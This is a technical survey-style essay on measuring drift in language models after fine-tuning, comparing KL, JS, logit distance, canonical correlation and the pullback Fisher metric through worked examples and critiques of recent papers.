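Kaplan and colleagues also tracked six measures of drift in a case where all six showed less drift with the same training method. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recall which countries 10,000 invented places are in, giving the places realistic names such as "Bergadena". Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on real places by about 10 points, while fine-tuning with the penalty, which they call self-distillation, lowered it by about 3.

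| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance of hidden states from their original values | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Change in similarities among known places | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Change in similarity between known and invented places | −0.09 | about 0 |
| Correlation between token rankings (originally 0.32) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Share of top tokens in common (originally 45%) | 17% | 36% |
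| JS | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The agreement makes it unlikely that the conclusion depends on one badly chosen measure. But the test only required ranking two training methods with very different amounts of forgetting, which is much easier than ranking similar models. The measures also don't all describe the same change. The rising rank correlation means the model's answers about invented places came to resemble its original answers about known ones, while the falling share of common tokens means its current answers about the two kinds of place became less alike. The measures therefore agree on the size of the disturbance but not its direction, although Kaplan and colleagues interpret both changes as interference between new and old facts.

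The JS measure compares the fine-tuned model's answer about an invented place with the original model's answer about a real place in the same country. Because the prompts differ, the value could be well above zero even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The gap between the two methods is small, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute to changes in question format that both methods share. Saturation may also contribute. If the values are in nats, 0.68 is almost at the maximum of 0.69, which leaves little room for a difference between the methods.

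Hidden-state distance was more informative here than in the toy task, perhaps because Kaplan and colleagues measured it on the knowledge at risk. They used the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of a known place's name. Under every condition, this distance rose to about 0.05 as the model learned the question format. With ordinary fine-tuning on invented places that had realistic names, it then rose to 0.11. When the invented places had names like "Loc_fcfb46ee" instead, it stayed near 0.05 and the model forgot very little. Apparently the first 0.05 of drift was harmless, and forgetting accompanied only the drift beyond it.

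The two kinds of name would also make a good test of the claim that KL on the new task determines forgetting. With a million invented places, the model learned both kinds perfectly, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with random ones. In both cases the probability of the correct answers had to rise from very low to nearly 1, so KL(base ‖ tuned) on the new questions was probably large in both. If the two values were similar, they could not explain the difference in forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues can already predict the order of forgetting from the base model alone, because the model forgot more when the base model's hidden states for the new names were closer to those for real cities.

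### Drift in word frequencies

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff et al., 2026) uses JS to track eight Qwen models as they train on German medical text. Each checkpoint answered the same medical prompts, and the paper computes the JS between the checkpoint's output token distribution and the original model's. This appears to compare how often each token occurs in the two sets of answers, not the next-token predictions at each position.

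Pooled frequencies, like the kernel estimate described earlier, ignore which prompt produced which output. If one model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another, and a second model does the reverse, their pooled JS is zero although they disagree on both. Pooled JS can therefore detect a change in vocabulary or style but miss a complete change in how a model answers particular prompts.

This was a reasonable choice for Doll and colleagues, who wanted to know when the models' style had settled. The JS measure reached 90 per cent of its eventual change after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens. Another model's preference for the adapted answers reached that point after 1.7 billion, and accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions after 3.5 billion. The gap between preference and accuracy is uncertain (p = 0.06, from six models), but ending training when JS levelled off could have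 meant stopping while the model was still gaining knowledge.

### Language drift in reasoning training

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses human language as the reference instead of an earlier checkpoint. Models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning sometimes write reasoning that people find hard to follow. The paper defines language drift as KL(human language ‖ model), averaged over prompts. It proves that supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on this drift, but reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not.

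The proof for supervised fine-tuning relies on the training loss. If the loss never rises above its starting value, the model can't push the probability of any training text too close to zero, which keeps the KL finite. But the upper limit on the KL may be enormous, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

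The contrast also depends on the direction of KL. Sullivan and Koller assume a finite set of possible texts, each with nonzero probability in human language. Under that assumption, KL(model ‖ human language) has a finite maximum for any model. JS, total variation and Fisher–Rao distance also have finite maximums, so neither kind of training would permit unlimited drift under any of these measures.

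Sullivan and Koller's other main theorem is that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can earn. It also depends on how KL(human language ‖ model) treats probabilities near zero. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 30 per cent of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do except that its chance of a wrong answer is one in a million. Its language drift is about 3.5 nats. If that chance falls to one in a trillion, the drift rises to 7.7 nats, although everything the model is likely to write is still readable. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts because the same reasoning now leads to a different conclusion. However, the theorem doesn't show that a model's writing must become hard to read for the model to earn more reward.

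The experiments measure legibility because nobody can compute a divergence from all human language. The researchers trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, then asked other small models to guess each answer from part of the written reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the other models found the reasoning harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the checkpoints had similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference. Before this training, Qwen could solve many of the problems, while Llama and Gemma could solve very few.

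Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drift arises when reinforcement learning has to discover new behaviour. They connect this with *RL's Razor*, arguing that if a model can already solve a task, the solution closest to the base model will also preserve its language. They tested only three small models on one dataset, which is limited support for the general claim. Their result for Llama and Gemma doesn't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model, because the two results measure distance from different references. Supervised fine-tuning on readable solutions can take a model far from its base while keeping it close to human language.

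## Does a small divergence between outputs mean that the internal states are alike?

Comparing two checkpoints by their outputs requires no lens, but a small divergence between the outputs does not show that the hidden states have hardly changed. If the outputs are identical, the last hidden states must be the same apart from a change of coordinates, provided the model meets a condition that most language models probably satisfy. If the outputs are only nearly identical, the last hidden states can be very different, and a small value of any divergence described so far does not rule this out.

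### Identical outputs

The result for identical outputs is called linear identifiability. Beatrix Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for models whose logit for a token y after a text x is the dot product f(x) · g(y). In a language model, f(x) is the final hidden state after normalisation, and g(y) is the token's row in the output matrix.

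Suppose two models have final hidden states with M numbers each and give every token the same probability after every text. Choose one token, y₀, as a baseline. The softmax denominator cancels when we divide one token's probability by another's, so

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. Using M different tokens as y gives M linear equations for the M numbers in f(x). Solving them gives f(x) = A f′(x), where f′(x) is the other model's hidden state and the matrix A is the same for every text.

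The equations have a unique solution only if the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in M independent directions, and A is invertible only if the hidden states also vary in M independent directions. Together, these requirements are the diversity condition. A model needs at least M + 1 tokens or classes to meet it. GPT-2 XL has enough tokens, with 50,257 tokens and 1,600 dimensions, but many image classifiers have fewer classes than dimensions, so they can't meet the condition.

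An invertible linear map can still change hidden states a great deal. If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A and every output vector by the transposed inverse of A, all the dot products stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. For example, suppose two texts have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles and have a cosine distance of 1. The map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, b) turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine distance is only 0.29. With the output vectors adjusted to match, the model's predictions would be exactly as before. (A transformer's final normalisation prevents some of these maps, but typically still allows many rotations.)

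Whether this counts as drift depends on the similarity measure. Canonical correlation ignores every invertible linear map, so it equals its maximum of 1 whenever the theorem applies. CKA ignores only rotations and uniform changes of scale, so it can be below 1 even when the outputs are identical. Some researchers prefer CKA's stricter standard because the relative sizes of activations can matter for a task. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim that one standard is right for every purpose. Ignoring invertible linear maps makes sense for studying what a linear classifier could recover from the hidden states, because the classifier can absorb the map into its weights.

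The theorem covers only the last representation before softmax. Two models could have identical outputs and final hidden states but different representations in earlier layers, if later layers undo the differences. Extending the result to earlier layers is an open problem.

### Nearly identical outputs

Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their hidden states are close to linearly related. They construct pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while their hidden states stay fixed and unrelated by any linear map.

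A small example with two-dimensional hidden states and four classes shows how this works. Each class has an output vector of length ρ, and the two models point these vectors in different directions:

| Class | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | right |
| B | up | left |
| C | left | up |
| D | down | down |

In both models, the hidden state for an input has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector of the correct class. In model 1, the hidden states for classes A and C are opposite, so they add up to zero. A linear map would have to send them to two vectors that also add up to zero. In model 2, the hidden states for A and C are at right angles, so their sum is not zero, and no linear map can send model 1's hidden states to model 2's.

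Both models still rank the correct class first. For an input from class A, both give A a logit of ρ and D a logit of 0. Model 1 gives B a logit of 0 and C a logit of −ρ, while model 2 does the reverse. As ρ grows, A takes nearly all the probability in both models, so their different logits for B and C hardly affect the divergence. KL(model 1 ‖ model 2) is 0.13 nats when ρ is 3, 0.015 when it is 6 and 0.00007 when it is 12. Each model's hidden states are the same for all three values of ρ, and the mean canonical correlation between the models stays at 0.5.

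Using another divergence would not reveal the difference in internal states. When ρ is 12, KL has the same value with its arguments reversed, JS is 0.000004, total variation is 0.000006 and Fisher–Rao distance is 0.007. All of them approach zero as ρ grows, because both models' outputs approach the same one-hot distribution.

The general proof uses the same idea. It swaps the output vectors of different classes, moves the hidden states along with them and then lengthens the output vectors. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models built this way, they found an even lower canonical correlation than in the four-class example.

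| Length of output vectors | KL(model 1 ‖ model 2) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

It follows that if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both have training losses as close to zero as you like and still have hidden states that are far from linearly related.

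Unlike language models, these models put nearly all their probability on one output for every input. When a language model divides most of its probability among ten tokens, those ten probabilities constrain its hidden state, but they give only nine of the M equations for that text, and M can be in the thousands. The remaining equations depend on tokens whose probabilities are so small that they hardly affect KL.

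The proof also shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Fine-tuning seems especially unlikely to produce one, because the tuned model starts with the base model's hidden states and would have to rearrange them while keeping its predictions almost unchanged. A small KL between two checkpoints of one model is therefore probably better evidence of similar hidden states than the theorem alone would suggest, but part of that evidence comes from the checkpoints' shared history.

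### What trained classifiers do

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They restricted the last hidden state to two dimensions so they could plot it. Images of the same class formed clusters, but the order of the clusters differed between training runs. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one model, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

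The two models performed similarly despite having different hidden states, but the KL divergence between them was not small. It was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, while a model that always gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30. The two-dimensional hidden state may also exaggerate the difference between the models' hidden states. Ten clusters arranged around a point can't all be neighbours, so their order can differ between training runs, whereas in a space with more dimensions many classes can be equally far apart.

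Another of their experiments suggests that larger networks may be more consistent. They trained small classifiers on synthetic data at five widths, from 20 random starting points per width, and kept those with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The wider networks had more similar hidden states, and their outputs were also more similar when measured by a new distance that compares log probabilities after rescaling them by how much they vary.

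Unlike KL, this new distance guarantees similar hidden states when it is small enough. In the simulated pairs above, it stays at about 1.32 while KL falls to 0.0001. But the guarantee applies only when the distance is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0003 for the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply.

### Logit distance

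A simpler alternative is the logit distance, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, analyse. To compute it, centre each model's logits by subtracting their mean, add up the squared differences between the two models' logits, average over inputs and take the square root:

d_logit² = average over x of Σ (uᵢ − u′ᵢ)²

Here uᵢ and u′ᵢ are the two models' centred logits for token i. Logit distance is a metric that weights all tokens equally, whether their probability is 0.5 or one in a billion. In the four-class example, it equals ρ√2, so it rises from 4.2 to 17 as ρ goes from 3 to 12, while KL falls from 0.13 to 0.00007.

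Nielsen and colleagues prove that d_logit² is always at least twice the KL divergence. Since logit distance is symmetric, this holds with the arguments of KL in either order, and a small logit distance guarantees that both directions are small. The converse requires an extra assumption. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ after every text, with τ below ⅓, then

d_logit² ≤ [4 (log τ)² / τ] · KL

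The factor in front of KL is very large for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which happens only if the model always gives every token the same probability. Even then, the factor is about 23 million. With a more realistic τ of one in ten billion, the factor is about 2 × 10¹³, so a KL of 0.001 nats guarantees only that the logit distance is below about 146,000.

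We can bound the logit distance without knowing the KL. If every probability lies between one in ten billion and 1, the log probability of a token can differ by at most 23 between the models, and the logit distance can't exceed about 5,150. Using the KL gives a tighter bound only when it is below 0.00000125 nats, which is far less than fine-tuning typically produces.

Nielsen and colleagues show that a better proof could improve the dependence on τ by at most logarithmic factors, and that replacing KL with JS doesn't improve it. To see why, suppose one token's probability rises from one in ten billion to 2.7 in ten billion. Its logit rises by about 1 relative to the others, so the logit distance is about 1. But KL in both directions, JS and total variation are all below two in ten billion, and Fisher–Rao distance is about 0.00001. These measures all weight a change by probability in some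 way, so changes in very unlikely tokens barely affect them.

### From logits to hidden states

A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (Mμ)

Here μ is the variance of the logits along the hidden-state direction that affects them least. If some direction barely affects the logits, μ is tiny and the guarantee is weak. This could easily happen in a model with thousands of dimensions, so logit distance may not give a useful guarantee for large language models either, although it avoids the factor of 1/τ.

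A perfect canonical correlation doesn't guarantee similar outputs. In the four-class example, suppose we rotate all of model 1's output vectors by a quarter turn and leave its hidden states unchanged. The old and new hidden states have a canonical correlation of 1 because they are identical, and the old and new output vectors do too because a linear map relates them. But every hidden state now points towards the wrong class. To avoid this problem, Nielsen and colleagues also define a dissimilarity that measures whether the hidden states and the output vectors have changed in compatible ways. It is zero only when the two models' outputs are identical.

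### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise KL(teacher ‖ student) and others to minimise the squared logit distance, then compared the students' hidden states with their teachers'. They averaged each result over five teachers with five students each.

The researchers used three datasets. The first was a synthetic task with seven classes and two-dimensional hidden states. The second was CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, with 50-dimensional hidden states. The third was SUB, which contains artificial bird images in 33 classes, with ten-dimensional hidden states. Each SUB image also has a label for one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the bird's crest. The researchers trained the SUB teachers so that a linear classifier could recover these attributes from their hidden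 states, and then tested whether the same was true of the students.

| Dataset and student's objective | Accuracy on classes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, KL | 0.999 | 0.580 | – |
| Synthetic, logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100, KL | 0.480 | 0.515 | – |
| CIFAR-100, logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 | – |
| SUB, KL | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
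| SUB, logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

On SUB, the students trained on KL named the class slightly more accurately than the teachers (0.93 against 0.91), but a linear classifier could hardly recover the attributes from their hidden states. Its accuracy was 0.06, compared with 0.92 for the teachers and 0.03 for random guessing. Students trained on logit distance kept most of the attribute information, and a variant that used absolute instead of squared differences did slightly better, at 0.75.

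The logits can pass the attributes on to the student because there are more logits than hidden dimensions. If the diversity condition holds, 33 class scores determine a ten-dimensional hidden state up to a linear map, so a student that matches all the scores also matches whatever a linear classifier can recover from the teacher's hidden state. However, KL gives little weight to the scores of unlikely classes, which contain much of this information.

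However, the experiments don't directly confirm the theorem about KL. On the synthetic task and SUB, the students trained on logit distance also ended up closer to the teacher in KL than the students trained on KL itself. The KL students' poor hidden states could therefore be partly due to less successful training rather than KL's insensitivity to unlikely classes. A more direct test would compare students with the same KL from the teacher. The results still support training on logits when a student needs to keep the teacher's linear structure, at least for small image models.

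Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models, where logit distance might have a drawback. It would sum over tens of thousands of tokens, most of which neither model is likely to produce in a given context. If the teacher's logits for those tokens are mostly noise, the student would learn that noise. A large logit distance between two checkpoints could likewise come mainly from tokens that have no practical effect on the text.

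### Ambiguous words

Measures of hidden states and outputs can also move in opposite directions within one model, as they did in late layers when *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* compared two uses of a word such as "bank". The averages for GPT-2 Small, using words with unrelated meanings, were:

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
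|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between hidden states | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| KL(first context ‖ second context) | 2.1 | 10.7 | 16.5 |

The researchers conclude that late layers still distinguish the meanings, but in a form that cosine distance increasingly misses. Some of the contrast arises because they kept only sentence pairs whose next-token predictions had a KL divergence above 0.5, which guarantees some divergence at the output. This selection doesn't explain why the cosine distance falls.

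Growing confidence could also explain part of the contrast. Suppose the logits for three tokens are (s, 0, −s) in one context and (0, s, −s) in the other. As s grows, the model favours the same token in each context more strongly. The cosine distance between the logit vectors stays at 0.5 for any positive s, but KL rises from 0.42 nats when s is 1 to 4.93 when s is 5. The results for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B fit this explanation. The cosine distance between their logits also fell in late layers, so the rise in KL must come from something that cosine distance ignores, such as the size of the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine distance between logits kept rising.

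To test whether the late hidden states still carry the difference in meaning, the researchers moved a word's hidden state from one sentence to the other and ran the remaining layers. After swaps in late layers, about 95 per cent of the model's top ten predictions matched those for the sentence that supplied the hidden state. This confirms that the difference is still there, but this result is almost inevitable near the end of a network, where the prediction at a position depends almost entirely on that position's hidden state.

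A control experiment provides better evidence that cosine distance still detects the difference in meaning in late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median late-layer distance between two meanings of a word was 0.48. It was 0.19 for a word that kept its meaning but changed position, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distance between meanings had fallen from its middle-layer peak but was still more than twice the control distance.

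The two measures also gave different results for how much of the distinction between the contexts remained when the researchers set the activations at a single layer of Llama to zero. In the layers that followed, the cosine distance between the two contexts fell by only about 4 to 14 per cent, depending on which layer they removed, while the KL between the predictions fell by 95 to 100 per cent. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the two measures fell by more similar amounts. The researchers found no clear architectural reason for the difference. Llama's KL values were extreme in the final layers, sometimes infinite, so part of the apparent collapse may reflect a very large starting value.

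### Circuits after fine-tuning

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used circuits to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for the attention heads (the separate units that carry out a layer's attention step) that mattered for answering chemistry questions. Their search method learns to find a small set of heads whose activations, when replaced, change the model's answer.

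The base model's circuit contained 297 heads, about half of those in the network. After two passes through the training data, the supervised model's circuit still included 59.0 per cent of those 297 heads, while the reinforcement-learning model's included 72.5 per cent. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its earlier skills, although it learned the new task more slowly. Yet its outputs had moved further from the base model's than the supervised model's had, as measured by KL(base ‖ tuned).

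The result from Rojas Nunez and colleagues is a useful counterexample to the idea that output divergence tracks internal change, but the evidence is limited. They tested only one model, and they don't give the KL values in their text, so the size of the reversal is unclear. The reinforcement-learning run also started from the supervised model instead of the base model, so the study compares supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

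Overlap between circuits also depends on their size. In another comparison from the same experiments, the supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and contained 52 per cent of the base circuit, while the reinforcement-learning model's had about 296 and contained 68 per cent. Choosing the same numbers of heads at random would give expected overlaps of 46 and 51 per cent, so size accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point difference between the methods. The supervised model's overlap is slightly above chance, which could mean that training reorganised the circuit or that the search finds different heads each time. Repeating the search on the base model would help show which.

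The circuits also come from chemistry questions, whereas the tests of earlier skills cover common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and programming. A model could keep its chemistry circuit and lose the heads it needs for programming. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on prompts from the earlier skills, while Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that KL predicted forgetting, measured it on prompts from the new task. One model could have a smaller KL than another on one set of prompts and a larger KL on the other set, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

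## Can change inside a network be measured by its effect on the output?

The pullback Fisher metric measures a small change in a hidden state by how much it alters the next-token distribution after passing through the rest of the network. This is a compromise between comparing hidden states directly with a distance, which counts every change, and comparing outputs with a divergence, which ignores internal changes that don't affect the prediction. The metric needs no lens, because the model's own later layers turn the hidden state into a prediction.

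### From a hidden state to the output

The later layers turn a small change δh in a hidden state h into a change of about J δh in the final hidden state (after normalisation), where J is the matrix of derivatives of that final state with respect to h. Each token's logit then changes by about the dot product of J δh with that token's row in the output matrix.

Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect after softmax, so only differences between the logit changes matter, and a difference matters more if it involves likely tokens. To second order, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its predicted probability:

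KL(before ‖ after) ≈ ½ δhᵀ G δh, where G = Jᵀ H J

H is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the predicted probabilities. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives this from the softmax formula. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to the final hidden state is the token's output vector minus the average output vector, and the Fisher information is the average outer product of each gradient with itself.

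G is called the pullback Fisher metric because it "pulls back" the Fisher metric on outputs, the one that Chentsov's theorem singles out, to an earlier layer. At the final hidden state, J is the identity matrix, so G equals H. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) studies that case and leaves intermediate layers to future research.

The length of the change is √(δhᵀGδh), which for small changes is the Fisher–Rao distance between the two predictions. KL in either direction and JS would rank these small changes in the same order.

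### A worked example

Suppose the final hidden state has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) for A, (−1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. If the hidden state is (0, −4), the logits are 0, 0 and −4, and the probabilities are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The diagonal entries of H are the variances of the output vectors under these probabilities, about 0.991 in the first dimension and 0.009 in the second. The covariance between the two dimensions is zero.

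| Change in hidden state | Changes in the logits of A, B and C | Predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | +0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.00495 | 0.00495 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0, 0, +0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.000046 |

Both changes have a Euclidean length of 0.1, but the first has about 110 times the effect on the output. The first shifts probability between two likely tokens, while the second only makes an unlikely token slightly more likely.

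The effect of a change at an intermediate layer also depends on the later layers, so the output matrix alone isn't enough to determine which directions matter there. Suppose the two changes occur one layer earlier, and the last layer divides the first coordinate by three and multiplies the second by three. The diagonal entries of G are then 0.110 and 0.081, so the two changes have similar effects.

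### How well the formula predicts small changes

Picozzi tested the formula on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi made small changes to hidden states a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each network, then compared the actual KL with the prediction. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. For small enough changes, this agreement follows from calculus, so the experiment mainly confirms that the derivatives were right and the changes were small enough.

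Another of Picozzi's experiments, on Pythia-410M, is more informative about larger changes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. In each of 303 trials, Picozzi removed one active feature and measured the resulting KL divergence. The feature's activation strength was already a good guide to the divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.896, but the formula's prediction was better, at 0.997.

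Both results come from a single author working with small models, and the code is available only on request.

### How uneven the metric is

If every direction in a hidden state affected the output equally, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix and Euclidean distance would be good enough. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far G is from this in GPT-2 Small by subtracting the closest multiple of the identity. The remainder was more than 97 per cent of the size of G, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure but describes the norm as the spectral norm.

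The percentage is less extreme than it sounds. A metric that weighted half of all directions equally and ignored the rest would score 71 per cent, and one that weighted only 6 per cent of directions equally would score 97. Wang and colleagues also report an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the effect, of between 2 and 17 per cent of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the effective rank at early and middle layers was below 0.2 per cent of 4,096 dimensions. But the approximation they used for these two models kept only 50 directions, so the effective rank could not have exceeded about 1.2 per cent.

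Ignoring G has a smaller practical effect than one would expect from these figures, at least in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues steered models from one verb form to another, such as "run" to "runs", by adding vectors to their hidden states. They compared a method that used G with an otherwise identical one that treated all directions as equal. For the same change in verb form, ignoring G caused a median of 1.3 times as much KL divergence among unrelated tokens in GPT-2 Small. The ratio was 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B at early and middle layers, but the difference was not significant at the deepest layers tested.

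Picozzi found larger benefits from accounting for G with different steering tasks on the 11 small models. Ignoring G caused about 12 times as much disturbance a quarter of the way through the network and about 7 times as much three-quarters of the way through. The formula predicted this benefit in advance, but less accurately for larger interventions. As the interventions grew tenfold, the average benefit fell from 92 to 76 per cent of the predicted value.

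### Coordinates within one model and between two

Raw distances between hidden states depend on a partly arbitrary choice of coordinates, a problem the pullback metric avoids. In the three-token example, suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every hidden state by ten and change C's output vector to (0, 0.1), which leaves all predictions the same. The change (0, 0.1) becomes (0, 1), so its Euclidean length is ten times greater. But the second diagonal entry of H falls by a factor of 100, so the predicted KL is still 0.000045. Any invertible linear change of coordinates also leaves the predicted KL the same, as long as the output vectors are adjusted to preserve the predictions.

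The metric is still unsuitable for comparing hidden states from two checkpoints. Suppose the original model is the base model and the rewritten one is its fine-tuned version, with hidden states of (0, −4) and (0, −40) for the same text. The base model's metric gives the difference, (0, −36), a KL of about 5.8 nats, although the two models make identical predictions. The metric describes how one model's later layers respond to a change, and fine-tuning may have altered those layers or the coordinates they use.

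Some uses of the metric within a single model also depend on the choice of coordinates. Finding the least disruptive way to steer a model involves inverting G, which is impossible if some directions have no effect on the output. Researchers therefore usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G, but the result then depends on the coordinates in which they add it. Picozzi tested this by changing the coordinates of Pythia-410M's final hidden states. Converting the added matrix to the new coordinates left the steering direction unchanged to within rounding error. Adding an identity matrix in the new coordinates instead gave a very different direction, with a median error larger than the original vector.

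### Comparing models through their outputs

Two models can be compared without matching their coordinates by measuring the distances between texts within each model and then comparing those distances. Picozzi used 200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia to compare ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, Picozzi measured the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of sentences, then calculated the rank correlation between one model's distances and another's to see whether the same sentences were close together or far apart in both. The models did not need to share a vocabulary.

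Picozzi found an average correlation of 0.88 across 29 pairs of models from different families when comparing only their outputs. With only cosine distances between hidden states, the average was 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for the last layer. Because each comparison was limited to either outputs or hidden states, none of these figures was calculated with the pullback metric.

The size of the gap depends on the similarity measure. Picozzi compared outputs and middle-layer hidden states in three ways on a second set of 160 texts built from templates.

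| Measure of agreement between models | Outputs | Middle-layer hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.935 | 0.755 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.778 | 0.710 |
| CKA | 0.975 | 0.935 |

Outputs agree more by all three measures, but the difference is only 0.04 by CKA. Replacing the Fisher–Rao distance between outputs made less difference. In a separate check, the correlation was 0.952 with Fisher–Rao distance, 0.947 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.935 with total variation. The conclusion that models share an output geometry therefore holds for any of these three choices.

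We should expect the outputs to agree more, because training pushes every model towards the same target, the distribution of human text, but doesn't require any particular arrangement of hidden states. As the four-class example showed, models can have almost identical outputs and unrelated internal states, so 0.88 is not evidence that the models work alike inside. It also doesn't mean that their predictions are nearly identical. Picozzi found that pairs of models with the same vocabulary often made substantially different predictions for individual sentences, even though they largely agreed on which sentences were similar.

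### Blind directions

Under the pullback metric, a direction has zero length if a small move along it leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. If we remove token C from the worked example, the second coordinate becomes such a direction, because A and B have the same value in that coordinate. More generally, Mabrok notes that the rank of H can't exceed the number of tokens minus one.

Language models have enough tokens to avoid this limit, but their hidden states can still change in some directions without affecting the output. For example, scaling up the hidden state just before the final normalisation has no effect. Changes in many more directions barely register in the metric because they affect only unlikely tokens, to which the metric, like KL, gives little weight.

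A change along a blind direction could leave the next token unchanged and still alter later ones. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, analyses how much information a final hidden state carries about tokens beyond the next one. Some methods for speeding up language models rely on this information to draft several tokens at once. Attention at later positions can also use information from the current position's hidden states.

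A direction that has little effect on the output for one prompt may also have a larger effect for another. Picozzi looked for one vector to make four small models prefer true statements and another to make them flatter users less. One version of each vector minimised disturbance to the output on the prompts used to find it, and a second version minimised it on four separate reference prompts. For the same effect on the original prompts, the first version disturbed the output on the reference prompts at least twice as much as the second. The test favours the second version, which was designed to protect the output on those prompts, but it shows that a metric from one set of prompts can underestimate the effect on another.

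Averaging G over many prompts reduces the problem, because a direction then has zero length only if it has zero length on every prompt in the set. But averaging can't identify a direction that affects the output only on prompts outside the set.

### Distant states and the path between them

Small moves in a direction can also have almost no effect on the output even when a larger move in the same direction changes it substantially. In the worked example, suppose the hidden state moves from (0, −4) to (0, 1). The probability of C rises from 0.009 to 0.58, and KL(before ‖ after) is 0.80. The formula gives 0.11 with the metric at the starting point and 3.05 with the metric at the end point. Both estimates are poor because the metric in this direction grows 27-fold between the two points.

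One solution is to divide the path into small steps, measure each with the metric at that point, and add up the lengths. Here the total is 1.53, which equals the Fisher–Rao distance between the two predictions because this straight line follows the shortest path between them. In a real network, a straight line between two hidden states may correspond to a very indirect path between predictions, and it may pass through states the network never produces.

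Cavanagh and colleagues tested the effect of the path using changes to prompts. Their metric measures changes in the embeddings of a user's message instead of an intermediate hidden state, but the principle is the same. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank and made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token. For every pair of versions, they compared several distances with the change in the next-token distribution, measured as the average of the KL divergence in both directions.

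| Distance between prompts | Rank correlation with KL, Qwen3-0.6B | Rank correlation with KL, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pullback Fisher, at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pullback Fisher, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Pullback Fisher, along a straight path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

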